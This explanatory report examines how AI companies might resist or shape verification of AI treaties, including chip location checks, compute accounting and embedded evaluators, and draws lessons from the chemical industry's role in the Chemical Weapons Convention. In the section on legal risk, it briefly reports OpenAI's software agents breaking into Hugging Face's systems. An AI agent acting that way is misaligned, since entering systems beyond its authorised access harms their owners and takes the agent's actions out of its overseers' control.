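# How AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers resist or shape the verification of AI treaties

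## What treaty verification would ask of AI companies, and what they could lose or gain

Treaty verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are complying. Governments have set up such checks for nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles, but no treaty on artificial intelligence yet gives inspectors the right to enter any site. Researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would need to examine, and nearly all of it is inside private companies. Those companies will try to influence whether governments sign such a treaty and how much its inspectors may see. The same company can have reasons both to oppose a check and to ask for it.

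### Why the checks fall on companies

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 to show how verification can help diplomacy. Once the superpowers had better ways of checking each other's missiles, they could strike bargains that neither would have risked before. Those missiles belonged to the two governments that signed the treaty, but companies own most of the chips, data centres and model weights that an AI treaty would need to check. The weights are the file of numbers a developer produces by running thousands of specialised chips for months over a huge body of data to make an advanced model, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

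AI companies work in three overlapping lines of business. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Cloud providers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, rent out computing power ("compute") from their own data centres, often to the developers. Chipmakers, chiefly Nvidia, design and sell the hardware.

Harack and his co-authors would build verification around chips because chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Satellites can show that a country is building data centres and power lines, but not what the machines inside are computing, so the country under examination has to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the work in two. A verifier must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute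 obey the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in spare hours at known sites or in hidden data centres. In both cases, a government has made a promise about its companies' conduct and can prove it is keeping that promise only by opening those companies to inspection.

### The checks, from mildest to most intrusive

The mildest check is a declaration, in which a company reports its sites, its chips and what it uses the chips for. Inspectors use the report as the baseline for later checks. Even a declaration carries a commercial risk, because a rival who knows how many chips trained a model and for how long can estimate roughly what the model cost and how efficient its makers are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive facts that the company will not publish. Baker and colleagues would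 prefer companies to make declarations through technology that lets a verifier confirm a statement without seeing the underlying data.

Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way of doing this. In the first, inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. In the second, the chip exchanges messages with servers around the world. Because no message travels faster than light, the response times limit how far the chip can be from each server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key stored in the hardware, and anyone who extracts that key can fake the location, so the method depends on the chip's resistance to tampering. The remote method may reveal only a chip's general location,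 but that is still commercially interesting information for a chipmaker because it shows where its customers are and which of them resell chips.

Inspectors visiting a data centre would see how many chips a cloud provider has, how it connects and cools them, how it guards the site, and perhaps whose work it hosts. But a person standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind the Harack report. A visit of this kind could therefore embarrass a cloud provider while revealing almost nothing about a developer's models, and inspectors would still be unable to say whether a forbidden model was in training.

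Verifiers have to check the computing itself, mainly through compute accounting. In an invented example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The operator logs how they are used, and the verifier confirms 6.9 million of them as permitted work, which leaves 300,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 2 million chip-hours, the operator cannot have completed it there that month. It could still have done part of the run, though, and seven such months, or seven such sites working together, would leave enough unexplained hours for the whole run. Scher and Thiergart worry about this because advances in distributed training may let scattered groups of a few thousand chips work together as a single cluster.

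What a company gives up depends on how the verifier checks its log. Re-running a sample of the declared work and comparing results is persuasive, but it requires the company's code and data. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, and security features inside the chips that record their activity. Power readings expose much less than code does, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could catch a well-resourced state trying to cheat, and note that temporary access to code would make them more reliable. Inspectors could instead leave the code alone and cap the flow of data in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, which would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to join a large training run. If no method gives enough certainty, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature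 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the chips switched off.

The most demanding arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Some companies already host such evaluators without a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using them to verify that companies keep promises to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A month later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had desks, company hardware and system access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations.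 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's assessors may receive saved versions of models from the middle of training, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. One of the four, Apollo Research, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as six people for four months under scoped rules of access.

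These evaluators learn things that aren't in the documents. They hear which experiments failed, what worries the engineers and what the company plans next, and they keep that knowledge when they leave. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Baker and colleagues consider simpler and better precedented than any of the hardware, also expose confidential knowledge, though to a lesser extent, and they depend on someone being willing to talk.

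### What a company could lose

The first thing companies could lose is their trade secrets, and their recent bargaining with evaluators suggests how much these matter to them. Sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said the companies feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. The remedies under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR because METR may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the facts a company most wants to hide can be the ones an assessor needs to judge the danger. A treaty inspector would face the same problem, and companies would also suspect the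 inspector of reporting to a foreign government.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools can make compliance credible without exposing anybody's secrets. Some of this works now. The Oxford group says that certain recent Nvidia chips already allow it at limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, while the most sensitive ones would need serious investment in secure data centres. For a developer with weights worth billions that is a promise about equipment that nobody has finished building, and caution seems reasonable. (Not everything a company calls a secret would count as one in court, where trade secrets have to meet a legal test.)

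The direct cost of verification is harder to judge. Re-running 1% of the declared work at the imaginary site above would take the equivalent of 100 chips running full time, which is bearable. Replacing chips that are not secure enough to monitor, which Baker and colleagues think might be necessary under some schemes, would be far more expensive. Delay is probably the larger worry for developers, because competitors gain weeks on a company that has to wait for an inspector before releasing a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has more than once given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though he has an interest in saying so.

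Inspections also carry legal risk, because they produce records that plaintiffs and prosecutors can request. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state's attorney general described that episode as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Companies that read that complaint will be more reluctant to let an outsider compile a list of their incidents. Anthropic keeps legally privileged material away from METR, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A treaty might reduce legal risk in one respect, though. Amodei calls some forms of coordination between rival developers "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because rivals who agree to slow down together could violate competition law. A rule that governments impose on all of them would not have that problem.

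### What a company could gain

Chipmakers and cloud providers might gain customers abroad. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and these restrictions affect harmless buyers as well as the military ones that worry Washington. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how a particular exported chip was being used, they could drop some of the blanket bans, and American companies could sell more. Companies would benefit only if governments trusted the checks enough to relax the bans, and a government might well adopt the checks and still keep the bans.

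For a developer, the greater benefit is assurance that its rivals face the same limits. Two developers might each accept a six-month delay for safety testing if the other did the same. But neither will go first, because a developer that waits alone loses customers, so neither delays, even though both would prefer that both did. Harack and colleagues compare the position of states to this problem, the prisoner's dilemma, and their Oxford colleagues make the same point about corporations, which want the rules that bind them to bind their competitors. Amodei uses the same reasoning to argue that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. National law can hold two American companies to the same limits, but including a Chinese competitor takes an agreement between governments, so a developer might want a treaty even if it dislikes regulation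 at home.

A developer would get far more assurance from an inspection of a rival's training runs than from the rival's own declaration that it has complied. Each developer therefore has reason to want intrusive inspections at every company except its own. Since a treaty would presumably apply one standard to everybody, a developer has to decide whether assurance about its rivals justifies opening its own training runs to inspection.

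A less admirable motive is forestalling, in which a company proposes or accepts a mild rule to head off a stricter one. Outsiders can rarely prove it, because a sincere first step looks the same. OpenAI tied its assessor programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, and ITPro's reporter took the programme as a response to political pressure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but complained that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. The programme may be a pilot that will grow. If it doesn't, and legislators still decide that the problem is in hand, OpenAI will have avoided stricter rules by doing relatively little.

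### Entrenchment, and the economics of asking for rules

The most common suspicion about AI companies that call for regulation is that they want entrenchment, the advantage a large firm gains when a rule costs its small rivals proportionally more. If verification cost every company a fixed $20 million a year for compliance staff, secure rooms and monitoring equipment, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it. A company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%, which could easily exceed its profit margin. If the cost instead rose in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay $100,000 and the advantage would disappear. The risk of entrenchment therefore depends on how much of a rule's cost is fixed and at what size the duty begins. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, which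 would exempt most small firms, but not a young company that raises a lot of money and trains a frontier model before it earns much.

George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something that industries acquire for their own benefit. The state can keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes and prop up prices, and the industry can offer votes and money in return. The industry tends to win because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, relating them to the strength of farming and railway interests. Economists now use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulated industry shapes the rules or their enforcement to serve itself instead of the public.

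*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm might welcome an expense. A price war costs the aggressor money now and pays off only if the victim gives up. Raising a rival's costs can pay off at once, even if the rival survives, because the rival has to charge more or sell less. The dominant firm can profit even if its own costs rise, as long as the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does. In the example above, the large company needs an extra $1 per $1,000 of sales to cover the rule, while the small one needs $200.

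Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes a coalition in the American South, where both groups favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason, and the bootleggers got one day a week without legal competition. By analogy, people who fear an AI catastrophe make the public case for inspections, and a leading developer quietly benefits. The analogy is imperfect because at a company like Anthropic the same person makes the moral argument and runs the business that might profit. Amodei mentions that his advocacy has brought accusations of regulatory capture. Alberto, who thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier, quotes a similar accusation in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, where the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* dismisses Amodei's plan as an attempt at "regulatory monopolies".

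According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), rapid innovation, concentrated resources and a large gap in knowledge between industry and regulators make the AI sector especially prone to regulatory capture. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn for advice to the companies they mean to regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture does not require bribery. It also observes, however, that big technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than lobbied for new ones to keep competitors out.

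Companies can also capture a check while it is being designed, long after legislators have passed the rule. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will directly pay the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, for evaluation work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had objected to assessors who have other significant business with the companies they assess. An international inspectorate would face a similar conflict of interest, because most of the few people who understand frontier training well enough to inspect it have worked for, or been paid by, the companies that do it.

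Still, a firm's support for a rule that benefits it does not show that the rule is bad. A law that requires smoke alarms enriches their makers and also saves people from fires. But a company's interest in a rule is a reason to check the details that could favor the company, such as the size threshold or its say over who inspects it. A company's opposition does not show that a rule is good either, since some inspection schemes would be expensive and useless.

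A single company's motives are hard to determine. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange about Anthropic's intentions between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei could point to a delayed model, aggressive filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and Calvin to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. His later essay proposes federal legislation that includes audits and embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads the proposal as a floor for regulation, with Amodei opposing any broad override of state law.

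Anthropic's arrangements for evaluators have three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval before they publish. METR, in the highest tier, does not, but Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

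## The chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies went through a similar negotiation in the 1980s over outside inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they ended up lobbying for the inspections. The treaty forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Governments finished negotiating it in Geneva in 1992, the United States Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, and it took effect five days later. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, inspects its members' chemical plants, including privately owned ones.

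Inspectors have to visit chemical plants because the ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, becomes mustard agent in a single step, and a satellite photograph will not show whether a factory is making the solvent or the weapon. Earlier arms treaties had barely touched private industry. The 1987 missile treaty opened two American contractors' plants to Soviet inspectors, whereas the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants. These figures come from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that is still a very good guide to what the treaty required of companies.

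### From opposing a ban to supporting one

The industry had not always favoured a ban. Part of it made poison gas during the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of chemical weapons. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then American manufacturers had learned from the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam that military work could ruin their reputations.

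The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its board made this formal policy in October 1987. The association also set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met regularly with government officials to discuss unsettled questions in the Geneva negotiations.

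In September 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra for the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons. The industry delegates represented some 95% of the world's chemical capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to help governments reach a ban. The conference also produced an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and gave negotiators practical advice on how chemical plants work. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the forum with a number of provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American association's working group, said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed.

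The companies sometimes asked for broader inspection. In June 1991 the associations urged negotiators to look beyond the plants that made dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries, and to cover any plant in the world that could make a chemical weapon or its ingredients. Inspectors would choose among these plants at random. Each plant would face low odds of a visit, competitors abroad would share the burden, and a government could not cheat simply by using an ordinary factory that was exempt from inspection.

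Negotiators widened the coverage, but by less than the industry had proposed. The American government first liked the industry's proposal but came to want narrower coverage, because some sensitive military sites made or stored the same chemicals and would have had to admit foreign inspectors. Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage, to protect their young chemical industries.

### What the companies feared

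Textbooks give the basic recipe for most common chemicals, so a chemical company's advantage often comes from small pieces of know-how, such as a better catalyst, the order in which ingredients enter the reactor, or a slight change of temperature at a key step. Companies leave much of this know-how unpatented because an improvement to a known process may not qualify for a patent, and because a patent has to describe the invention to everyone, including foreign firms that ignore the patent.

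An inspector could learn a lot about a company by walking around its plant. Labels on containers show who supplies the raw materials and how pure they are, and instrument panels show temperatures and pressures. Residue from a valve can reveal what else the company makes on the same equipment, and production records may reveal its customers and costs.

Industrial spying was already common. In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the 11 chemical firms that replied reported attempts to steal their information, and six of the incidents alone had cost them $86 million. This is weak evidence, since only 246 of the 5,000 companies approached replied and victims had more reason to do so. But it suggests that thieves had plenty of ways to steal information without treaty inspections, which is awkward for the treaty's opponents. Current or former employees took part in 37% of the chemical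 incidents.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that treaty inspections would increase the risk of industrial espionage only marginally. A foreign company that wanted a particular secret would have to get its agent onto the right inspection team, tell him exactly what to look for, and hope he could obtain it under escort. Bribing an employee would be easier. This seems right about deliberate plots, but it is less reassuring about an inspector who happens upon something valuable and sells it or merely gossips with colleagues. The office worried about both. Experienced chemical engineers make the best inspectors, and many would come from rival firms and hope to go back. Some analysts therefore wanted to bar inspectors from industry jobs for five years after they left.

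The analogy with AI is imperfect. A chemical engineer who memorises a pressure reading has a useful hint, but his employer still needs a factory and some skill to exploit it, whereas copied model weights are the finished product. However, an AI inspector does not need to take the weights away, and a company can guard one file more easily than it can hide a plant's pipes.

Companies also worried about their own government. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including foreigners, request federal records. A study for the manufacturers' association found that many chemical firms already obtained competitors' regulatory filings this way, by hiring law firms or consultants to request them. The study also warned that a trained engineer could reconstruct a secret process by combining harmless-looking data. The industry therefore wanted to declare its production in broad ranges rather than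 exact figures.

### The trial inspections

Governments tested the rules before agreeing on them, together holding more than 200 trial inspections at their own government and industrial sites. The United States had completed seven by 1993. Its first took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia, where preparation reportedly took 100 hours of staff time and cost $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that this was a good guide to the burden of a real inspection, which would involve foreigners and different procedures.

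The second trial, at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore in March 1990, covered the whole sequence for a maker of thiodiglycol. The company declared its activities, inspectors made a first visit to establish a baseline, the two sides drafted an agreement about later visits, and the inspectors then came back for a routine inspection. Alcolac kept its sensitive drawings in a locked container at the plant, where inspectors could consult them on a return visit without taking them away. (The inspectors did leave with some calculations and sketches for their report.)

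The third trial, at Monsanto's plant in Luling, Louisiana, in September 1990, directly tested the industry's main fear. The team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and whose job was to find out as many of its secrets as he could. By looking at the equipment and reading the records, he worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. He had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, did none of the normal inspection work, and had looser supervision than his colleagues, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But he used nothing that a real inspector would lack. An AI developer could run the same experiment by putting one of its own engineers on a mock inspection team and asking at the end what the engineer had learned.

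Most of the remedies were cheap. The Office of Technology Assessment advised companies to plan an inspection route that avoids unrelated work, train escorts, turn off computers and cover sensitive equipment. It warned against excessive precautions, since tape can hide a gauge as well as an expensive shroud.

In April 1997 the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention claimed in *Industry, business support CWC* that the manufacturers' association had tried out the treaty in "seven full-fledged trial inspections at chemical facilities". But two of the seven American trials completed by 1993 were only simulations, and four took place at commercial plants that made chemicals listed in the treaty. The claim was an exaggeration unless the association was counting different exercises.

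### Schedules, thresholds and a ceiling

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how easily someone could turn them into weapons and how much legitimate use they have. A fourth category takes in most other organic chemicals. Stricter rules apply to the more dangerous substances, and a plant has duties only if it handles more than a set amount. The main rules, as the Office of Technology Assessment set them out in 1993, were these:

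| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a report | Notice before a routine inspection | Limit on routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g | 24 hours | Depends on the plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | Two a year per site, within a national ceiling |
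| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | Two a year per site, within the same ceiling |

Each year, inspectors may make up to three routine visits plus 5% of the number of declared sites in the last two categories in any one country, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive eight visits. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and each site beyond that lowers the chance that any one of them will be visited. If the United States declared 1,900 sites, a plant's chance of a visit would be about 1% a year. The cap protects the countries with the largest chemical industries, and it means that inspectors will rarely see most of the plants that the industry's own 1991 proposal would have exposed to random checks.

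A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals normally negotiates a "facility agreement" through its government. The agreement settles where inspectors can go, which records they can read and where they can take samples. If a plant relies on a secret catalyst, the agreement might let inspectors sample the raw material and the finished product but not the mixture in between, which contains the catalyst. The company can also ask inspectors to analyse the samples on site and report only whether they contain chemicals controlled by the treaty.

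That last protection weakens verification. The convention bans every toxic chemical made for war, including those not yet invented, but a test for known substances would probably miss a new one. AI treaty designers will face the same problem if they let companies restrict inspectors to checking for a list of forbidden practices.

Negotiators added an annex on confidentiality after suggestions from the chemical industry. It requires the inspectorate to request only the minimum information and to share it internally only with staff who need it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The head of the agency can waive an inspector's immunity from prosecution after a serious breach, but this achieves little unless the inspector is in a country that is willing to prosecute.

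### How managed access came about

Routine visits to declared plants would not catch a government that made weapons elsewhere, so the treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site it suspects in another member's territory. Rebarber (1994), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, recounts that the United States at first wanted these inspections anywhere and at any time, but later dropped this for a British proposal called managed access. Under managed access, the host may shield unrelated secrets but must still answer the inspectors' question.

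Once the inspectors arrive, the two sides negotiate for up to 72 hours over what the team may see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict which tests the team runs on samples and limit which inspectors enter a particular area. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means, such as providing more records or letting inspectors walk through a room once the machines are covered. The host must give the team some access to an undeclared site within about five days of the challenge, and the visit can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

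The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the negotiations' chairman wrote to defend his draft, presents these rules as reconciling assurance against cheating, respect for the host's sovereign rights and the prevention of abuse. Critics considered the rules a retreat. Five days is long enough to move some equipment and clean some surfaces, but thoroughly decontaminating a production line is harder, and sensitive instruments can detect tiny traces.

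Managed access benefited the chemical companies, but governments needed it to protect their own secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that, although American negotiators often stressed the industry's trade secrets, military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem in the talks. Something similar could happen with AI. A government that runs classified work on a cloud provider's chips will want limits on inspectors for its own reasons, so the provider will not have to ask for them.

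The industry itself preferred routine inspections. A challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, and companies reasoned that governments would seldom take the political risk of challenging a plant that inspectors could already visit. The treaty also lets the agency's 41-member executive council block a frivolous challenge within 12 hours, and the allocation of council seats favours countries with large chemical industries.

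### Weighing the industry's motives

American chemical companies accepted checks on their legitimate business in order to outlaw weapons they had already stopped making, so the ban itself cost them nothing. This may be the most important difference from AI. A treaty that limited the training of advanced models would restrict frontier developers' main business, so they would probably bargain harder over the limit itself as well as over the inspections.

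That explains why the industry could support the treaty, but it had other reasons for putting so much work into it, of which the best documented is influence over the text. The association calculated that it would do better inside the negotiations than if governments presented it with a finished treaty, and the results bear this out. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995) collects the scripts of government seminars for companies. In them, officials said that American negotiators had repeatedly consulted the industry and defended its positions on confidential information, facility agreements and limits on intrusiveness, and that the treaty now included these positions. The officials had reason to flatter the companies they were trying to win over, but the more detached account by Congress's advisers agrees with theirs. It also quotes an analyst who considered the industry's support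 conditional on careful inspection procedures that inspectors would scrupulously observe.

Reputation mattered too, and the association listed it among its reasons in 1978. It explains why large producers did not want to publicly oppose a ban that the public liked, but not why they spent hours on sampling rules, since a press release would have earned much of the same goodwill. The Office of Technology Assessment expected companies to support the treaty in public and defend their interests in the implementing law and the technical talks in The Hague. An AI company's support for a treaty should probably be judged by its conduct at those same stages. Even in 1997, the association's president complained that senators were always startled to find the chemical industry lobbying for the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

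The convention also restricts chemical sales to non-members, to press reluctant countries to join. For its first three years, exporters could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-member only with a certificate stating how the buyer would use them, and after that they could not sell them at all. Sales of Schedule 3 chemicals also needed certificates, and members could tighten that rule after five years. The United States had insisted on these sanctions under Presidents Reagan and Bush, but they would apply to American companies if the Senate rejected the treaty.

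The association estimated that $500 million to $600 million of trade a year was at risk. The treaty's supporters used the number inconsistently: one White House sheet applied it to trade in both directions, while another, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, described $600 million as sales. The sum was about 1% of the $60 billion that the industry exported annually, a figure the association's president gave in a letter quoted in the White House Working Group's *Business backs the CWC*. The loss would have hurt the firms concerned, but the industry could have borne it. The threat to trade explains the urgency in 1997, when the treaty was about to start with or without the United States, but not the association's support for a ban since 1978, before anyone had written the trade rules.

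Another Heritage paper, Spring's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), suggested that the association had a different commercial motive for supporting the treaty, the hope of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The association replied that the convention did not override American export controls. This was legally correct, but the companies did want looser controls. In 1993 they were asking Congress to bring American rules, which covered equipment and technical data as well as chemicals, into line with the treaty's narrower ones. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that this change would give them a strong incentive to support the treaty, but doubted that they would see much benefit for a decade. Spring offered no evidence that the hope of more sales decided the association's position, and such a distant benefit seems unlikely to have done so.

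### The opponents, and the firms that were not in Geneva

The Senate nearly voted on the treaty in September 1996, and Heritage published Spring's paper for that vote. He estimated that more than 7,700 American facilities might have to report or accept inspectors, at a direct cost to business of up to $200 million a year. That is about $26,000 per facility, and about 4% of the $4.9 billion that the industry spent on environmental rules in 1992, by the manufacturers' association's count. Spring gave no calculation for his largest figure, indirect costs of billions of dollars a year.

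The treaty's opponents had a better argument about small firms. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records a hearing on 15 April, nine days before the final vote, at which the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, set out to show the damage the treaty would do to business. His witnesses included Kevin Kearns of the United States Business and Industrial Council, a lobby for smaller manufacturers, and executives from Spears Manufacturing and Dixie Chemical. Helms pointed out that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee that big companies get along well with big government and that this acts as a barrier to smaller competitors. The same argument, that regulation entrenches large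 firms, is made about AI.

Helms was right that the large producers had done the negotiating. Most small companies and their associations had lacked the time or staff to follow the talks in Geneva, and many did not know that the treaty would apply to them. When the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars about it in early 1993, 110 came. Some of these small firms had more to lose than the large producers. The country's roughly 230 makers of custom chemicals usually had fewer than 100 employees and less than $40 million in annual sales. Many depended on expertise in a single process that a knowledgeable visitor might recognise. They also changed products often to suit customers, and the treaty would make them report unexpected production of listed chemicals, in some cases five days before it began.

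Helms's argument was weaker on the question of who would bear the burden. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that 11 facilities would fall under Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. Another 1,800 or so companies would only have to report that they made large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals. The White House similarly expected the treaty to cover about 2,000 companies, of which about 140 were likely to receive routine inspections. Many of those 140 belonged to the manufacturers' association. The other 1,800 would tick a box for the range of their production without naming the chemicals, which is close to what the industry had asked for.

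The association therefore directly represented less than a tenth of the companies covered but a large share of those that inspectors were likely to visit. By 1997, groups with smaller members had also endorsed the treaty, including the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, most of whose 260 member companies were small. The National Federation of Independent Business said the treaty would not affect its members and that claims of its opposition were "100% incorrect". The drug manufacturers' association also supported ratification, although it later took a very different view of inspections for biological weapons.

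The wide gap between the estimates came partly from changes to the rules. In 1993 the government had expected at least 10,000 plants to make reportable amounts of ordinary organic chemicals. By 1997 negotiators had exempted or were about to exempt makers of polymers, explosives and pure hydrocarbons, as well as plants that made chemicals by biological processes. Some of the gap also arose because some estimates counted plants and others counted companies. Even after the vote, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a client advisory from the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro, cited an official estimate of 3,000 manufacturers in the broadest category. Biden's numbers probably reflected the final rules better than Helms's, but few companies could have known which to believe.

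If the trial in West Virginia is any guide, a visit would cost a custom manufacturer with $40 million in annual sales 0.025% of its revenue. At the Defense Department's lower figure of $200,000 for a complex or secret site, it would cost 0.5%. Neither would drive many firms out of business, though a small firm would notice the second. Since the treaty placed its heaviest duties on a few plants and exempted small producers of common chemicals, it was poorly suited to shutting out competitors. The remaining worry was leaked secrets, which could hurt a company with one product much more than Dow or DuPont.

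### What the Senate and Congress added

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, but opponents won substantial concessions, the most important of which concerned warrants. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. For a routine visit under a neutral plan, an inspector can get an "administrative" warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. This procedure is poorly suited to a challenge inspection, which starts from a suspicion. The Senate required the government to obtain an administrative warrant for a routine inspection that a company refuses, and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection.

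The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country take account of its constitutional obligations when it grants access during a challenge inspection. If a judge refuses the warrant, the owner can keep the inspectors out and, according to Congress's advisers, the United States will still be complying with the treaty. The Fourth Amendment would also apply to inspections of AI companies, and the government would probably have fewer past inspections to cite in support of a warrant.

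To make the threat of punishment more credible, senators also arranged to withhold American money from the agency unless it waived the immunity of any inspector who stole business secrets. The implementing law, which Congress passed in October 1998, lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security and forbids sending samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

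A violator can make on-site tests inconclusive by scrubbing the equipment or by switching the reactors from sarin to a closely related legal product, such as the pesticide methyl parathion. The treaty therefore lets inspectors send samples to a better laboratory elsewhere. The United States now requires that laboratory to be American when the samples come from American plants, so a foreign government that suspects one of those plants must rely on analysis done in the United States. The rule also gives other governments an excuse to demand the same, which would leave Americans relying on laboratories in the countries they suspect.

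Later experience has partly settled the arguments of 1997. Delay was a real problem, since the implementing law came a year and a half after the treaty took effect and American companies did not file their industrial declarations until 2000. Fears of abusive challenge inspections look overblown, because no government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. But this also means that nobody has tried managed access in the kind of confrontation negotiators designed it for.

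Leaks are much harder to judge, because a company often learns that it has lost a secret only when a foreign competitor starts selling a similar product for less. By then it may be impossible to tell whether an inspector, a former employee or a burglar was responsible.

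## The drug industry and the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents the largest American drug companies, supported the chemical treaty but was much more resistant when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. After more than six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and one of its stated reasons was the risk to companies' secrets.

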